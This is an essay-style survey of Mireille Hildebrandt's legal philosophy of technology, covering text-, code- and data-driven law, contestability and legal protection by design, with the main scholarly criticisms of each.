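# The influence and criticism of Mireille Hildebrandt's legal philosophy of technology

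## Hildebrandt's argument and the terms it uses

Mireille Hildebrandt is a Dutch lawyer and philosopher who studies how computing changes law. She earned her law degree at Leiden and wrote a doctoral thesis in the philosophy of criminal law at Erasmus University Rotterdam, according to a speaker biography at the analyst firm KuppingerCole. In 2002 she joined the research group on Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS) at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, whose profile page, *Mireille Hildebrandt*, still lists her as a research professor. She also held a chair in the computer science institute of Radboud University in Nijmegen, where she taught law to master's students from 2011 to 2019. She retired from Radboud on 1 July 2024 and is now professor emerita, according to the university's announcement, *Hildebrandt to be Professor Emerita from July 2024*.

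Her central claim is that modern law, and the protection it gives people against the state and other powerful parties, depends on the technology of written and printed text. Systems that calculate, predict and act may not support the same protection, so people will have to build it into them. Three works carry most of the argument:

- 2015: In *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law*, Hildebrandt argues that technologies which predict and pre-empt what people do threaten privacy, non-discrimination, due process and the presumption of innocence. She asks lawyers and computer scientists to engage with these technologies and not to reject them.
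- 2019: The article *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* gives her theory of privacy for a world of machine learning, in which software finds statistical patterns in data.
- 2020: *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk* grew out of her Nijmegen course. It is a textbook of European law for programmers, and its first chapter is a compact history of law and its media.

### From speech to computing

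Hildebrandt starts from a society's information and communication infrastructure, or ICI, her term for the dominant means by which it stores and shares information. Speech, handwriting, print and computing have each served as an ICI. People seldom notice the ICI they live in. In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, she remarks that text is to lawyers what water is to fish.

To explain what an ICI contributes to law, she borrows the word "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is what an environment or artefact makes possible for a particular user. In *Affordance*, Hildebrandt quotes Gibson's description of what the environment offers an animal, "what it provides or furnishes, either for good or ill". A flight of stairs affords climbing to most adults, but not to a small baby or someone in a wheelchair. The affordance is a relation between the stairs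 and the person, and it changes if either does, for instance when a builder adds a ramp or the adult breaks a leg.

In *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency*, Hildebrandt (2016) says that to afford something is to make it possible without causing it. Stairs, for example, afford climbing but do not make anybody climb. She uses the word at two levels. An ICI affords certain kinds of law, and law in turn affords protection to the people who live under it.

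In a society without writing, norms exist in speech and memory. Nobody can cite a text in their own defence, and Hildebrandt notes that such societies have no independent court in which people can contest how they are treated. Writing records norms outside human memory and takes them to readers the author never meets, who have to interpret them without the author's help. Print then multiplied identical copies. The growing volume of legal text required systematic codes and judges with long training, and those judges came to stand between the ruler who issued the law and the people subject to it. In Hildebrandt's terms, print afforded modern positive law, which is the law that is valid in a jurisdiction because a sovereign has laid it down.

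Computing has other affordances. A printed page stays the same whoever reads it, but the owner of a website can measure how readers behave and change the site in response. Hildebrandt's example is A/B testing. A company builds two versions of a page that differ in some detail, such as the colour of a button, and sends half of its visitors to each. Software records what they click, and the company keeps the version that brings in more purchases, then tests another detail. Visitors don't see any of this happening. Credit rating and crime mapping apply similar methods to decisions about people. Software infers what someone will probably do, and an organisation acts on the inference before the person has done it, which Hildebrandt calls pre-emption.

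Hildebrandt concludes that if print helped to make legal protection possible, a society that moves its affairs from print to computing cannot assume that the protection will move too. In *Legal Protection by Design*, she wants to keep written law and expects it to survive in an altered form, much as speech survived the arrival of writing, but she argues that some of the protection it used to give will need to be designed into computer systems. The rule of law came out of political struggles in the age of print, and she thinks extending it to computing will take deliberate effort by lawyers, computer scientists, citizens, politicians and industry.

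### The rule of law and contestability

A government rules *by* law when it both issues written rules and decides what they mean. Under the rule *of* law, the legislature writes the rules, but an independent court makes the final decision on their meaning, and the government must accept that decision even when it loses. Hildebrandt considers this division very important because it allows contestability, the practical ability of those affected by a decision to challenge it and have it reviewed.

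Hildebrandt traces contestability to language. Legal words such as "reasonable" have no exact meaning, so each side can argue for a reading, and the court has to justify the one it adopts. Her textbook illustrates this with *US v. Jones* (2012), in which American police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS after their warrant expired. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which dates from 1791, forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", but its drafters could not have foreseen satellite tracking. The Supreme Court found unanimously for the suspect, but its judges gave different reasons. Justice Scalia relied on the physical intrusion on the man's property, which helps only people whose property the police have touched. Justice Sotomayor relied on how much a record of someone's movements reveals, and her reasoning would cover many more cases. Lawyers study the reasons in such a judgment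 more closely than the result because the reasons will shape later decisions.

Argument also has to end at some point, and people need to foresee roughly how the law will treat them, so Hildebrandt puts a "double play of contestability and predictability" at the heart of the rule of law. She draws here on the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, from whom she takes the view that law has three aims: legal certainty, justice and instrumentality, by which she means its usefulness for carrying out policy. When these aims conflict in a particular case, a judge has to decide between them. Hildebrandt rejects any theory or system that settles the conflict in advance by always putting the same aim first. Legalism always puts certainty first, and she thinks it fails to achieve even that, because unforeseen events keep unsettling what a rule means.

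### Text-driven, code-driven and data-driven law

Hildebrandt distinguishes three kinds of law, or of things called law, by the medium that carries them. An invented case shows the differences. A woman receives unemployment benefit under a statute that lets the agency stop payments to anyone who misses an appointment "without good reason". She missed one because her father fell ill.

Text-driven law is law that people make and apply through written language, which they must interpret and can dispute. An official reads the statute, considers whether a father's illness is a good reason, and writes to the woman with a decision. The decision has what lawyers call legal effect. It changes her entitlement, in the same way that a registrar's declaration makes two people married rather than just reporting that they are. In legal reasoning of this kind, a certain effect follows if certain conditions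 hold. Deciding whether they hold is difficult because the official has to interpret the facts and the rule in light of each other. If the official decides against her, the woman can argue in court that looking after a parent is exactly the kind of reason the statute is meant to cover. If the court agrees, its reasons will help the next claimant.

Code-driven law consists of legal norms or policies written as computer code that applies them automatically, although Hildebrandt also includes systems that leave the last step to an official. To automate the benefit rule, a programmer first has to replace "good reason" with conditions that a machine can check, such as a medical certificate in the claimant's own name or proof of a job interview. The woman has neither, so her payments stop. In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) describes this kind of automation as folding enactment, interpretation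 and application into a single stroke. All three happened when the programmer wrote the conditions, long before the father fell ill. The agency can add an exception for sick parents, and after the next dispute one for sick neighbours, but on her account the list will always lag behind events, which is what she means when she writes that code freezes the future.

The woman may still have a right of appeal. Hildebrandt worries that if many claimants use it, litigation will reduce the savings that justified the system, which gives the legislature a motive to restrict appeals. She also thinks code-driven "law" is a misnomer and would call it public administration or technological management.

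Data-driven law is legal prediction or decision-making derived from statistical patterns in data. Suppose the agency trains a model on thousands of earlier claims and their outcomes, and the model gives the woman a high probability of losing a dispute over her benefit, perhaps because she has moved house twice and missed an appointment before. Nobody has interpreted "good reason". Even if such scores are right for most claimants, hers comes with no argument she could answer. COHUBICOL, the research project that Hildebrandt led from 2019 to 2024, contrasts code-driven law, which can force people to act in a particular way, with data-driven law, which can predict a legal outcome without giving arguments for it.

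Hildebrandt adds two reasons why such predictions may go wrong. Engineers can train a model only on past data, so they have to assume that future cases will resemble past ones closely enough. People also respond to predictions about them. Once claimants learn that moving house raises their score, some will avoid moving or stop reporting it, and the old pattern no longer holds.

Agencies can combine code and data. In Hildebrandt's example of a fraud-detection system, a model estimates the probability that a claimant is cheating, and code stops the benefit once the estimate passes a preset threshold. She also cites a news report that a faulty system in Sweden had stopped welfare payments to as many as 70,000 unemployed people. Her lecture slides, *From Text-Driven Law to Data- and Code-Driven Regulation* (2019), quote an account that officials at the Swedish Public Employment Service discovered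 the problem when they noticed that the system was not producing expected letters to claimants.

### Legal protection by design, the onlife world and the incomputable self

Legal protection by design (LPbD) means building technical systems so that people keep their fundamental rights and can see and contest how the systems steer them. For the woman in the example, this would require at least a justification for the decision and an effective appeal, ultimately to an independent court. Hildebrandt contrasts LPbD with "legal by design", building systems so that compliance with a legal rule is automatic. She considers that phrase a contradiction in terms, because a rule that nobody can disobey is discipline or administration and no longer law.

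In the onlife world, people can no longer separate being online from being offline. The philosopher Luciano Floridi coined "onlife" in 2007, the European Commission's Onlife Initiative later elaborated it, and Hildebrandt developed the idea for law. She also takes the word to suggest that surroundings behave as if they were alive when they register what people do, predict what they will do next and adjust accordingly.

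Hildebrandt uses "the incomputable self" for her claim that no computation of a person is complete or final, and that privacy should protect this openness. She argues that engineers can compute the same person's behaviour in several ways, each yielding a different identity, and that the person, who speaks as "I", can always take a stance on any description of her and so change what it describes. She does not mean that everyone has a hidden core which computers cannot reach. Privacy in this sense is itself an affordance. It depends on walls, on friends who do not pry, on courts that will act against intruders, and increasingly on how engineers design the automated systems that make decisions about people.

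## Text-driven law: its reception and the charge of determinism

Much of Hildebrandt's later work rests on the claim that modern law depends on print, but this claim is easy to overstate. Hildebrandt denies that print produced the rule of law by itself. That view would imply that the people who fought for independent courts hardly mattered, and that computing will settle the future of law whatever anyone does. Her argument therefore depends heavily on what exactly print contributed.

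### From the printed page to the independent court

Hildebrandt's 2015 book calls modern law "deeply dependent upon the printing press", in a passage she quotes in *Modes of Existence*. By a mode of existence she means the way in which something exists. A table exists as a physical object, whereas a contract exists because people treat certain words or gestures as making one. In a society where a raised thumb concludes a contract, a biologist could describe every muscle in the hand without finding the contract. Law likewise exists through acts of speaking and writing that change people's legal position. Hildebrandt argues that writing, and print even more, gives these acts properties that speech lacks.

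The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a ban on vehicles in a park to show that ordinary words are clear in most cases but uncertain in borderline ones. Suppose a legislature prints such a ban, and decades later a warden stops a woman on an electric scooter.

1. Print fixes the words. The ban reads the same after scooters appear as it did before, so people have to fit old words to new circumstances.
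2. Print also separates legislators from their readers. A listener can ask a speaker whether "vehicles" includes scooters, but the rider cannot ask the legislators, who are somewhere else and may have lost their seats. COHUBICOL's *Conclusions*, the last chapter of the project's study of text-driven law, compares an election to the death of an author, because a new legislature takes over the old one's text.
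3. Readers therefore have to interpret. The warden and the rider must each decide what "vehicle" means, and the legislators have lost control of the answer. Some answers are still wrong, since a text that could mean anything would mean nothing.
4. Interpretations can differ, which allows the rider to contest the warden's. She might argue that the ban was about the noise and danger of cars.
5. The dispute has to end, or nobody will know whether to ride in the park. A court picks one reading and gives reasons that fit earlier judgments and the rest of the law.

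COHUBICOL calls the need for interpretation the "hallmark" of modern positive law. The idea that a text's distance from its author is useful comes from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who, COHUBICOL notes, called it "productive distantiation". Hildebrandt extends the point to custom and legal principle, arguing that even unwritten law depends on writing because people can call a norm unwritten only if they also have written ones.

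The use of print explains why somebody has to decide what the ban means, but not who that should be. A ministry could print the ban and also decide for itself whether it covers scooters, and the text would be just as fixed and just as far removed from the people who wrote it. In Hildebrandt's own historical account, the choice of judge is political. An old maxim described the king as the mouth of the law. Montesquieu gave that role to the judge, and on the reading she adopts, he did so to stop legislatures and administrators from judging their own cases. Print therefore supports contestability fairly directly, but the independent court also needed people who wanted one and had the power to set it up.

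COHUBICOL cites Hildebrandt's view that modern democracy and the rule of law are affordances of map-making as well as of the printing press. Modern states claim authority over a territory, and officials and courts need to know where that territory ends.

### COHUBICOL and later legal theory

Hildebrandt developed the argument furthest in COHUBICOL ("Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law"), a project funded by the European Research Council. Its core thesis was that software for making or applying law could transform the way law exists. The researchers began with text to find out what might be lost.

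The result was the *Research Study on Text-Driven Law* of September 2023, by Diver, Duarte and colleagues, including Hildebrandt. The study examines how far basic legal concepts, such as jurisdiction, legal subject and legal effect, depend on speech and text. Its discussion of legal effect shows why this matters. Someone who commits a crime becomes punishable at that moment, even if the police never find out. Being punishable is a legal status, while punishment is an event that may or may not follow. Hildebrandt suggests that computational law may consist only of events. A system that deducted fines automatically would punish a person without first leaving a period in which she is punishable but can still contest that status.

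A follow-up study from COHUBICOL compares Hildebrandt with Bruno Latour, the French sociologist whose phrase "mode of existence" she adapted. Latour described law mainly as a distinctive way of speaking and treated physical media as secondary, whereas Hildebrandt makes them central to her account.

Hildebrandt led the project and co-wrote the 2023 study, so both show her developing the argument but are little evidence of whether other scholars accept it. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, is better evidence of her influence. Ződi and Bódig group her with the legal scholars Roger Brownsword and William Lucy in what they call the "legal theory of code". They report that Brownsword relies heavily on some of her arguments and that Lucy, who wrote in 2022 of the "death of law", builds explicitly on both Hildebrandt and Brownsword.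 They also use her distinction between data-driven and code-driven law to limit their subject to code that makes breaking a rule impossible or very hard, leaving aside the prediction of judgments.

Ződi and Bódig are sympathetic, but they think her contrast between text and code is too sharp. Her picture of law as argument about meaning suits crime, injury, property and contract, where courts often decide afterwards what somebody should have done. Modern states also produce huge amounts of what they call compliance regulation, which tells people in advance what to do, often step by step. A duty to fit a building with a fire alarm of a certain specification leaves very little to argue about compared with a duty not to injure others through carelessness, although it too is a written rule that an official has to apply. Putting law in text therefore does not guarantee much room for argument,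 and a detailed checklist is already similar to a computer program.

Hildebrandt's account can accommodate the fire alarm rule. A building's owner can leave the alarm out and argue in court that the rule should not apply, even if she will probably lose. COHUBICOL treats the possibility of contesting a norm in court as a condition of law, and classes any norm without it as discipline, management or administration. But Ződi and Bódig have shown that the amount of argument varies widely within text-driven law, and Hildebrandt's favourite examples come from the areas with the most argument.

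The article also questions how far code removes human guidance. In one of Brownsword's examples, a golf club first penalises players who drive their carts off the path and later buys carts that cannot leave it. The players no longer have a rule to obey or break, but somebody chose the carts' settings, and the law can address that person. On this view, code moves the rule from the players to the people who control the carts, and a lawyer's job is to identify those people.

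### The 2017 symposium

In 2017 the journal *Critical Analysis of Law* published reviews of *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* by Brownsword, Ryan Calo, Julie Cohen, Ian Kerr and Charles Raab, along with Hildebrandt's reply. Kerr and Cohen each took an idea from the book and made more use of it than Hildebrandt had.

Kerr, a Canadian scholar of law and technology, chose defaults. A default is whatever holds until somebody changes it. In *The Devil Is in the Defaults* he argues that a careful reader could mistake this for a minor topic in the book, when Hildebrandt's central thesis depends on it. He sorts her "shifting defaults" into four kinds:

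- Natural defaults are human capacities such as memory. Writing shifted this one by giving people a store outside their heads, and culture and politics changed with it.
- Technological defaults are the settings that come with a product. Users can change them only as far as the maker permits, and many never notice them.
- Legal defaults fill gaps that people leave, such as a rule about delivery that applies when a sales contract gives no date. Courts and legislatures control them and are supposed to do so for the public good.
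- Normative defaults are established habits. Once a usage has settled, people who depart from it meet disapproval.

Kerr worries mainly about the difference between legal and technological defaults. Both steer people who have made no choice, but private companies alone decide the technological ones. He proposes that legislatures require "privacy by default", so that products start with the setting that protects the user most.

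Kerr ends by asking whether smart technologies could ever *legitimately* displace the rule of law, and strongly hints that they could not. Hildebrandt warns that the displacement may happen, which is a separate question, since a company or ministry could bring it about without any right to do so. Kerr's answer gives people a ground for resisting but does not reduce the danger.

Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, considers what the book implies for fundamental rights in *Affording Fundamental Rights* (2017). She argues that smart technologies, which shape and pre-empt what people believe and choose, reveal a gap in how lawyers talk about rights. She says lawyers must also discuss affordances if their way of talking about rights is to remain effective.

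Suppose two countries' constitutions protect private correspondence in the same words, but shops in one country sell envelopes and shops in the other sell only postcards. In the second country, anyone who handles the mail can read it, even though no official has restricted the right. Comparing the constitutions would not reveal this difference. Online, the companies that write messaging software decide whether those who carry a message can read it. Cohen later brought the idea into privacy theory.

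In her reply, *Law As an Affordance*, Hildebrandt returns to the link between law and its technologies. She repeats her warning that pre-emptive computing may not support a rule of law under which people can test and contest decisions made without their awareness. She adds that this warning does not commit her to economic, political, social or technological determinism.

Hildebrandt's reply also broadened her central term, affordance, which drew a new objection. In *Artificial Intelligence, Affordances and Fundamental Rights* (2018), Christoph Graber, a legal sociologist in Zurich, reports that some reviewers felt the book lacked a full theory of affordance, and that Hildebrandt responded by speaking of the affordances of law itself as well as those of technologies. Graber thinks this weakens the concept. He valued it as a way of describing how material things and social life affect each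 other, which he thinks it cannot do if a legal system has affordances in the same sense as a machine. Diver, in *Law as a User*, also finds problems with treating law as an affordance.

COHUBICOL kept the wider use. The project grants that designers mostly apply the word to objects, such as courthouse steps, but argues that analysing only the objects misses what they mean as parts of an institution. A claimant climbs the steps because a judge inside can decide her case. That is a fair reason to study both the objects and the institution, but it does not answer Graber's complaint. The steps will hold a claimant whatever the government thinks of her, but the court protects her only while officials obey its judgments. Using one word for both makes it harder to see which parts of legal protection depend on materials and which depend on people's continued cooperation.

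### Whether "affords" means "determines"

Media determinism is the view that a society's communication technology determines its institutions, leaving little room for politics or choice. The word "determinism" appears in this debate mostly because Hildebrandt keeps rejecting it. Graber objects to her reply on the grounds that one of her concepts has become too broad.

In a later article, *How the Law Learns in the Digital Society*, Graber (2021) discusses determinism, but he mentions Hildebrandt only in passing and does not accuse her of it. He criticises the German legal theorists Thomas Vesting and Karl-Heinz Ladeur, who study how speech, writing, print and computer networks have shaped law. He argues that they merge the technical and the social, and so lose the difference between what people intend and what machines cause. Hildebrandt cites Vesting as a fellow student of law's dependence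 on writing, but she insists on this difference when she separates legal effect from physical cause.

Ződi and Bódig come closest to accusing Hildebrandt of determinism. They write that she and Brownsword discuss social and institutional trends only sporadically, and so give the impression, "perhaps unwittingly", that technological progress itself transforms law. Their own explanation starts from the modern administrative state, where voters and interest groups keep asking for regulation, governments struggle to pay for enforcing it, and officials then find it hard to turn down software that is expected to save money. This is a reasonable objection to her account of the present, though it does not address her history of print. She does, however, recognise the appeal of saving money when she writes about automated decisions.

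Hildebrandt's argument about print can be read in several ways, but she cannot mean that print is sufficient for the rule of law. If it were, every government with printing presses would be subject to the rule of law, yet rule by law, as she describes it, also works through written rules. COHUBICOL says outright that the spread of print did not "cause" or "logically imply" the rule of law.

Some of Hildebrandt's wording suggests instead that the rule of law requires text, as when she ties its principles to what the large-scale use of text makes "possible or impossible". That claim would be hard to defend, because protection that came from print may also have other sources. It would also mean that moving law into computer systems ends the rule of law, however carefully those systems are designed, yet she calls for careful design in much of her work. In the proposal for COHUBICOL she declares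 her loyalty to "potentially novel incarnations of the Rule of Law", and in 2016 she wrote that the way law exists is not immutable. In her lecture slides, *A Philosophy of Technology for Law* (2021), she asks what to preserve of text-driven law and what could be done better. These statements leave room for a rule of law under other technologies that might not need text, even if the one that grew up with print does.

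The remaining claim is that print helped people contest rules. It gave them a fixed text to point to and a reason to argue about its meaning, and those arguments could succeed where independent courts existed. This claim is clearly weaker than determinism, but it is enough to support Hildebrandt's warning. If people can contest a rule partly because its writers are not there to settle its meaning, they lose that opportunity when a programmer fixes the meaning in advance, unless somebody gives them another. The inference would hold even if print had played no part in creating the courts.

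It does not show how much protection people stand to lose, though, and it does not support predictions that law is about to end. That would require knowing how much of that protection came from print and how much from courts, parliaments and political movements, perhaps by comparing countries that had printing for centuries, some with independent judges and some without. Hildebrandt draws on historians and theorists of writing and print such as Elizabeth Eisenstein and Walter Ong, but her argument is conceptual and does not make this comparison.

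The weaker claim is also hard to refute. If people keep their protection in a heavily computerised state, Hildebrandt can say that somebody must have built it in, and if they lose it, she can say that she warned them. Her distinction between conditions in which a technology may "overdetermine" its effects and conditions that merely favour them could make the claim more exact. A printed ban on vehicles in a park favours argument, since a scooter rider can still enter and give the warden her reasons. Software that cuts the scooter's motor at the gate enforces the ban immediately, although the rider might still sue the council afterwards. A researcher can find out how much the scooter's design determines by checking whether the rider learns why the motor stopped and whether a court could order the council to let her in.

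## Legal protection by design: adoption and the charge of vagueness

If a scooter's software cuts the motor at a park gate, the council could require the software to tell the rider why and to keep a record that she can take to court. Hildebrandt calls this approach legal protection by design (LPbD). It is her main practical proposal, but even sympathetic readers have complained that she does not explain how to carry it out.

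### From Ambient Law to a legal duty

Legal protection by design began under the name "Ambient Law", which echoes "ambient intelligence", a vision of rooms and streets that use sensors to adapt to the people in them. In *The Challenges of Ambient Law and Legal Protection in the Profiling Era* (2010), Hildebrandt and the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops argued that democratic legislatures should put legal norms into such technology, with safeguards that would let people contest its decisions.

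By 2011 Hildebrandt was writing about "legal protection by design", and in her 2015 book she set three conditions for any technology that steers behaviour. It must be compatible with enacted law, people must be able to resist it, and they must be able to contest it in court. The second condition rules out surroundings that leave people no choice, and the third rules out hidden steering, since people can't challenge a rule they don't know exists.

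The book also explains why existing rights may need new rules. Hildebrandt thinks a right should keep its substance when a new technology arrives, but this may require a law about that particular technology. A right of appeal, for example, is much less useful if software acts before the person knows there is anything to appeal against.

In *Saved by Design?*, a short note on nanotechnology, Hildebrandt (2017) warned that design is "not a panacea". Good design makes protection possible but does not guarantee it. She argued that the law has to require protective design and make companies liable, because companies with no interest in paying for it will otherwise leave it out. She also wanted developers to offer more than one way of modelling the world, so that people could test and dispute a system's calculations.

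Hildebrandt's descriptions of legal protection by design (LPbD) are not entirely consistent. In 2017 she wrote that it requires engineers to translate legal conditions into technical requirements. In her 2020 chapter on code-driven law, she wrote that it starts from asking how a system affects people's rights, not from translating a written norm into code. The two are compatible if the "legal conditions" are safeguards such as a right of appeal, which an engineer can support without coding the rule under dispute. A reader who misses this distinction could easily confuse LPbD with the ideas she opposes.

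"Legal by design" means automatic compliance. Lippe, Katz and Jackson used the phrase in a 2015 article on banking regulation. They proposed that a bank collect all its contracts, turn each into data and query the data for risks, because the rules had become too complicated for human experts to handle alone. Hildebrandt replies that if no human auditor can understand the rules, none can check whether the software has got them right. She adds that the regulations serve a public interest in healthy financial markets, which a bank's own route to compliance may not serve.

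She also distinguishes LPbD from the work of the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in *Code* that law, social norms, markets and architecture all regulate behaviour, and that software is the architecture of the online world. Hildebrandt thinks these forces overlap too much to count as separate, and that how far code controls people depends on what each system lets them do. Lessig's scheme describes how software regulates people, whereas LPbD requires that people keep certain rights when it does.

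### A benefit system built two ways

The difference between legal by design and legal protection by design (LPbD) is clear in Hildebrandt's example of a fraud-detection system that stops a benefit once a claimant's score passes a preset threshold. Engineers train the software on past cases to find factors, such as spending patterns, that tend to accompany fraud.

Suppose a statute lets an agency suspend a benefit on "reasonable suspicion" of fraud. Under legal by design, a programmer decides that an 80 per cent probability of fraud counts as reasonable suspicion and sets the payment system to suspend benefits automatically at that threshold. A man who has sold his late mother's furniture and deposited the cash scores 84 per cent. His benefit stops that night, and he finds out when his rent payment fails.

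Legal protection by design would preserve the man's ability to challenge the decision. In the 2020 chapter, Hildebrandt says automated decision systems must provide at least an effective right to appeal, a meaningful explanation of the system's logic, a legal justification for the decision, and an independent court to hear claims that these rights have been violated. Elsewhere she also requires that people be able to see how a system steers them. She does not apply these requirements to the fraud detector in detail, so the right-hand column below is an illustration.

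| What Hildebrandt requires | How an agency might provide it (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Visible steering | A letter tells the man that software has flagged him, two weeks before any payment stops. |
| An explanation of the logic | The letter names the cash deposits as the main reason for his score. |
| A legal justification | An official states which section of the statute applies and why the deposits amount to reasonable suspicion. |
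| An effective appeal | Payments continue until an official with the power to overrule the software has heard him. |
| An independent court | The agency keeps the score, the data and the version of the software for a judge to examine. |

Hildebrandt insists that explaining the software does not justify the decision. If an agency stops a man's income because cash deposits raised his score, an engineer might explain perfectly why the deposits had that effect. The agency would still have to say why the statute allows it to stop his income, and it may be unable to do so once he produces a receipt showing that the cash came from selling furniture.

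Putting an official in charge of the appeal does not guarantee a real review either. Hildebrandt asks whether a decision still legally counts as automated when the human who makes it does not understand the software's output or has no power to depart from it. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its maker tested 137 features of offenders and found seven that correlated strongly with reoffending. Judges who use the score to decide on parole or detention remain fully responsible for their decisions, but Hildebrandt thinks the program's apparent objectivity may strongly influence them.

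### Separating what code has merged

Even a well-run appeal would not remove Hildebrandt's objection to the 80 per cent rule. The programmer who set the threshold decided what "reasonable suspicion" means for every future claimant, so interpreting the law and applying it became a single step. If a parliament legislated directly in code, enacting the law would become part of the same step. Hildebrandt objects that this ends up "collapsing the distance between legislator, executive and court".

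Hildebrandt does not expect more automation to restore that distance. An agency could have software extract rules from statutes and judgments, but somebody would have to decide which features of the texts matter, and many low-paid legal workers, perhaps students, would have to label them. All of these people would be interpreting the law. Automating the labelling as well would build their choices deeper into the design, where a claimant is even less likely to find them. She also worries that agencies will accept only the kinds of appeal that their software can process. The man might face an online form whose menu of permitted reasons does not include selling a dead parent's furniture.

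Sileno (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, agrees in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* that current systems have these problems but treats them as gaps in the technology. He asks what would happen if engineers "unfolded" enactment, interpretation and application again by design.

Sileno begins by questioning how different text and computing are. People have to interpret legal texts, so he thinks "text-guided law" is a better name than "text-driven law". People can also dispute a computer's output by asking whether the claimants in the training data resemble today's claimants, or whether the programmer left out a relevant fact or rule. He concludes that computer systems can deliver legal certainty only if somebody takes away the chance to ask such questions.

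He also considers and rejects adding principles of justice and policy aims to the code as further rules. Nobody can be sure that a formal version of justice is correct, and politicians often have good reasons not to spell out everything they want. He would rather assume that any system may go wrong, so engineers should build in "intervention points", where people can appeal against a decision and courts or other authorities can overrule the process that produced it.

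Sileno uses "normware" to name a third level of a computer system, besides hardware and software, at which engineers deal with norms. Some normware regulates behaviour, such as a policy on who may open a file. Other normware defines what counts as what. Ordinary programs are poorly suited to expressing norms because they consist of instructions to do things, and a prohibition is not an instruction to do anything. Sileno finds declarative programs more promising, in which the programmer states conditions that ought to hold and can rank them in case they conflict.

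In the benefit system, the agency might store the rule "suspend payments on reasonable suspicion" in one place and the definition "a score above 80 per cent counts as reasonable suspicion" in another. A court could then strike down the definition and keep the rule, and the agency could find everyone who had lost money because of the definition. This would answer part of Hildebrandt's objection, since the interpretation would be easy to find and change. But the agency would still have interpreted "reasonable suspicion" before the man sold the furniture, and that interpretation would apply until someone got it overturned.

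Sileno describes his contribution as mainly conceptual, so it does not show that such a system would work in a real agency. His position is closer to Hildebrandt's than his title suggests, because both want people to be able to appeal and courts to be able to overrule the machine. They differ mainly over what to call the result. Hildebrandt would still call it public administration rather than law.

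### The complaint that LPbD is vague

Not every reader of the 2015 book objected that it was vague. Jewell (2016), reviewing it in *SCRIPTed*, praised its depth and precision. He reported Hildebrandt's requirement that mechanisms for steering people be "visible and contestable" but did not ask how anyone would build such mechanisms.

Laurence Diver, a legal scholar who had worked as a web developer, argued in his 2018 article *Law as a User* that Hildebrandt uses affordances to diagnose the threat to law but hardly uses them in her solution. She mentions designing affordances "only in passing", although designers have worked with the concept for decades. He also warned lawyers against using the concept loosely. Saying that a court "affords" ways of challenging surveillance means little more than that it provides them, unless somebody studies which people can pay for a case and how the procedure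 treats them.

Diver proposed treating the law as one of a product's users and asking what the product must do for it. He applied this to software that Sony BMG put on music CDs in the mid-2000s to enforce copyright. To satisfy the law, the software had to refuse copying. But anyone who switched off a Windows feature that ran discs automatically could copy the music, so for people who knew this, the software only discouraged copying or even allowed it. The example shows that analysing affordances can produce exact findings about a design. But Diver's analysis measures how well software enforces a rule, which is closer to legal by design than to LPbD.

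In his later book he turned to the protection of users. Diver (2022), in *Digisprudence*, repeats that Hildebrandt sets out overarching goals without concrete suggestions for reaching them, and then develops design criteria of his own. He starts from characteristics that make code a troubling source of rules and matches them with things designers should provide:

- Code applies its rules rigidly, so users should have a choice.
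- Code is opaque, so users should be able to find out where it came from, what it is for and how it operates.
- Code takes effect immediately, so designers should build in delay.
- Code can be hard to change once it is running, so somebody should be able to oversee and correct it.

The overarching aim is contestability, which includes giving courts evidence they can examine. Diver also looks at how to build these criteria into programmers' coding tools, so that programmers would deal with them as they work. He argues that nobody should release code that does not meet such standards.

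These criteria are much closer to a specification than anything in Hildebrandt's book. A built-in delay might matter most to the man with the furniture, because it would give him time to find his receipt before he missed the rent. Diver finished *Digisprudence* while working on COHUBICOL, Hildebrandt's research project, and thanks her in the book. His criticism is therefore partly an attempt to complete her work.

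Jukka Ruohonen, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, is more sceptical of "by design" principles in general. In *"By design" principles considered harmful*, Ruohonen (2025) argues that lawmakers mostly use them as slogans and that they can contradict each other. For example, sharing data under "open by design" can conflict with keeping outsiders out under "secure by default". Finland followed "open by design" and openly distributed geolocation data, which allegedly turned out to contain sensitive details about critical infrastructure.

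LPbD contains similar conflicts. If the agency tells claimants exactly which deposits raise their scores, it helps honest people defend themselves but also teaches dishonest ones to avoid detection by keeping their cash at home. Ruohonen calls Hildebrandt's ideas sensible and suggests a proportionality test for such conflicts, but he mistakenly writes that she advocates "legal by design", which she rejects, as well as LPbD. That a sympathetic reader could confuse the two suggests that their similar names have made her argument harder to follow.

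*From Ethics to effective Legal Protection* (Moraes, 2026), a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, tries to apply LPbD using details taken from legislation. It compares LPbD with "ethics by design", which asks developers to build in values such as fairness. Moraes's example is a hypothetical system, based on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, that helps officials decide who may receive social benefits. In the scandal, the tax authority's software treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud. The authority wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned in January 2021.

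Moraes argues that ethics by design would have encouraged the agency to test for bias but would not have settled who decides when fairness conflicts with efficiency, or how a family could challenge the decision. He illustrates legal protection by design with duties from the European Union's AI Act. The agency would have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, the system would have to keep logs, and the people affected could demand an explanation and complain to a regulator.

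An organisation can do these things, but nearly all of them come from the Act, so a developer could follow them without having heard of LPbD. Moraes also gives cookie banners as an example of LPbD, though he acknowledges that many use deceptive designs to get people to accept more tracking than they realise. If the term covers both those banners and an audit log that helps a family win in court, it is little help to a developer deciding which to build. And since Moraes works at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Hildebrandt's own university, his paper is little evidence of how far the idea has spread.

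### What an engineer could take from it

Hildebrandt has never claimed to offer a finished method. In the 2015 book she called developing one a "vertiginous challenge" for lawyers and computer scientists, and in 2020 she argued that no single design would suit policing, healthcare and welfare alike. The plan for COHUBICOL was to work out requirements through thought experiments in which lawyers questioned computer scientists, without building any applications. That helps explain why the results are hard to use as instructions.

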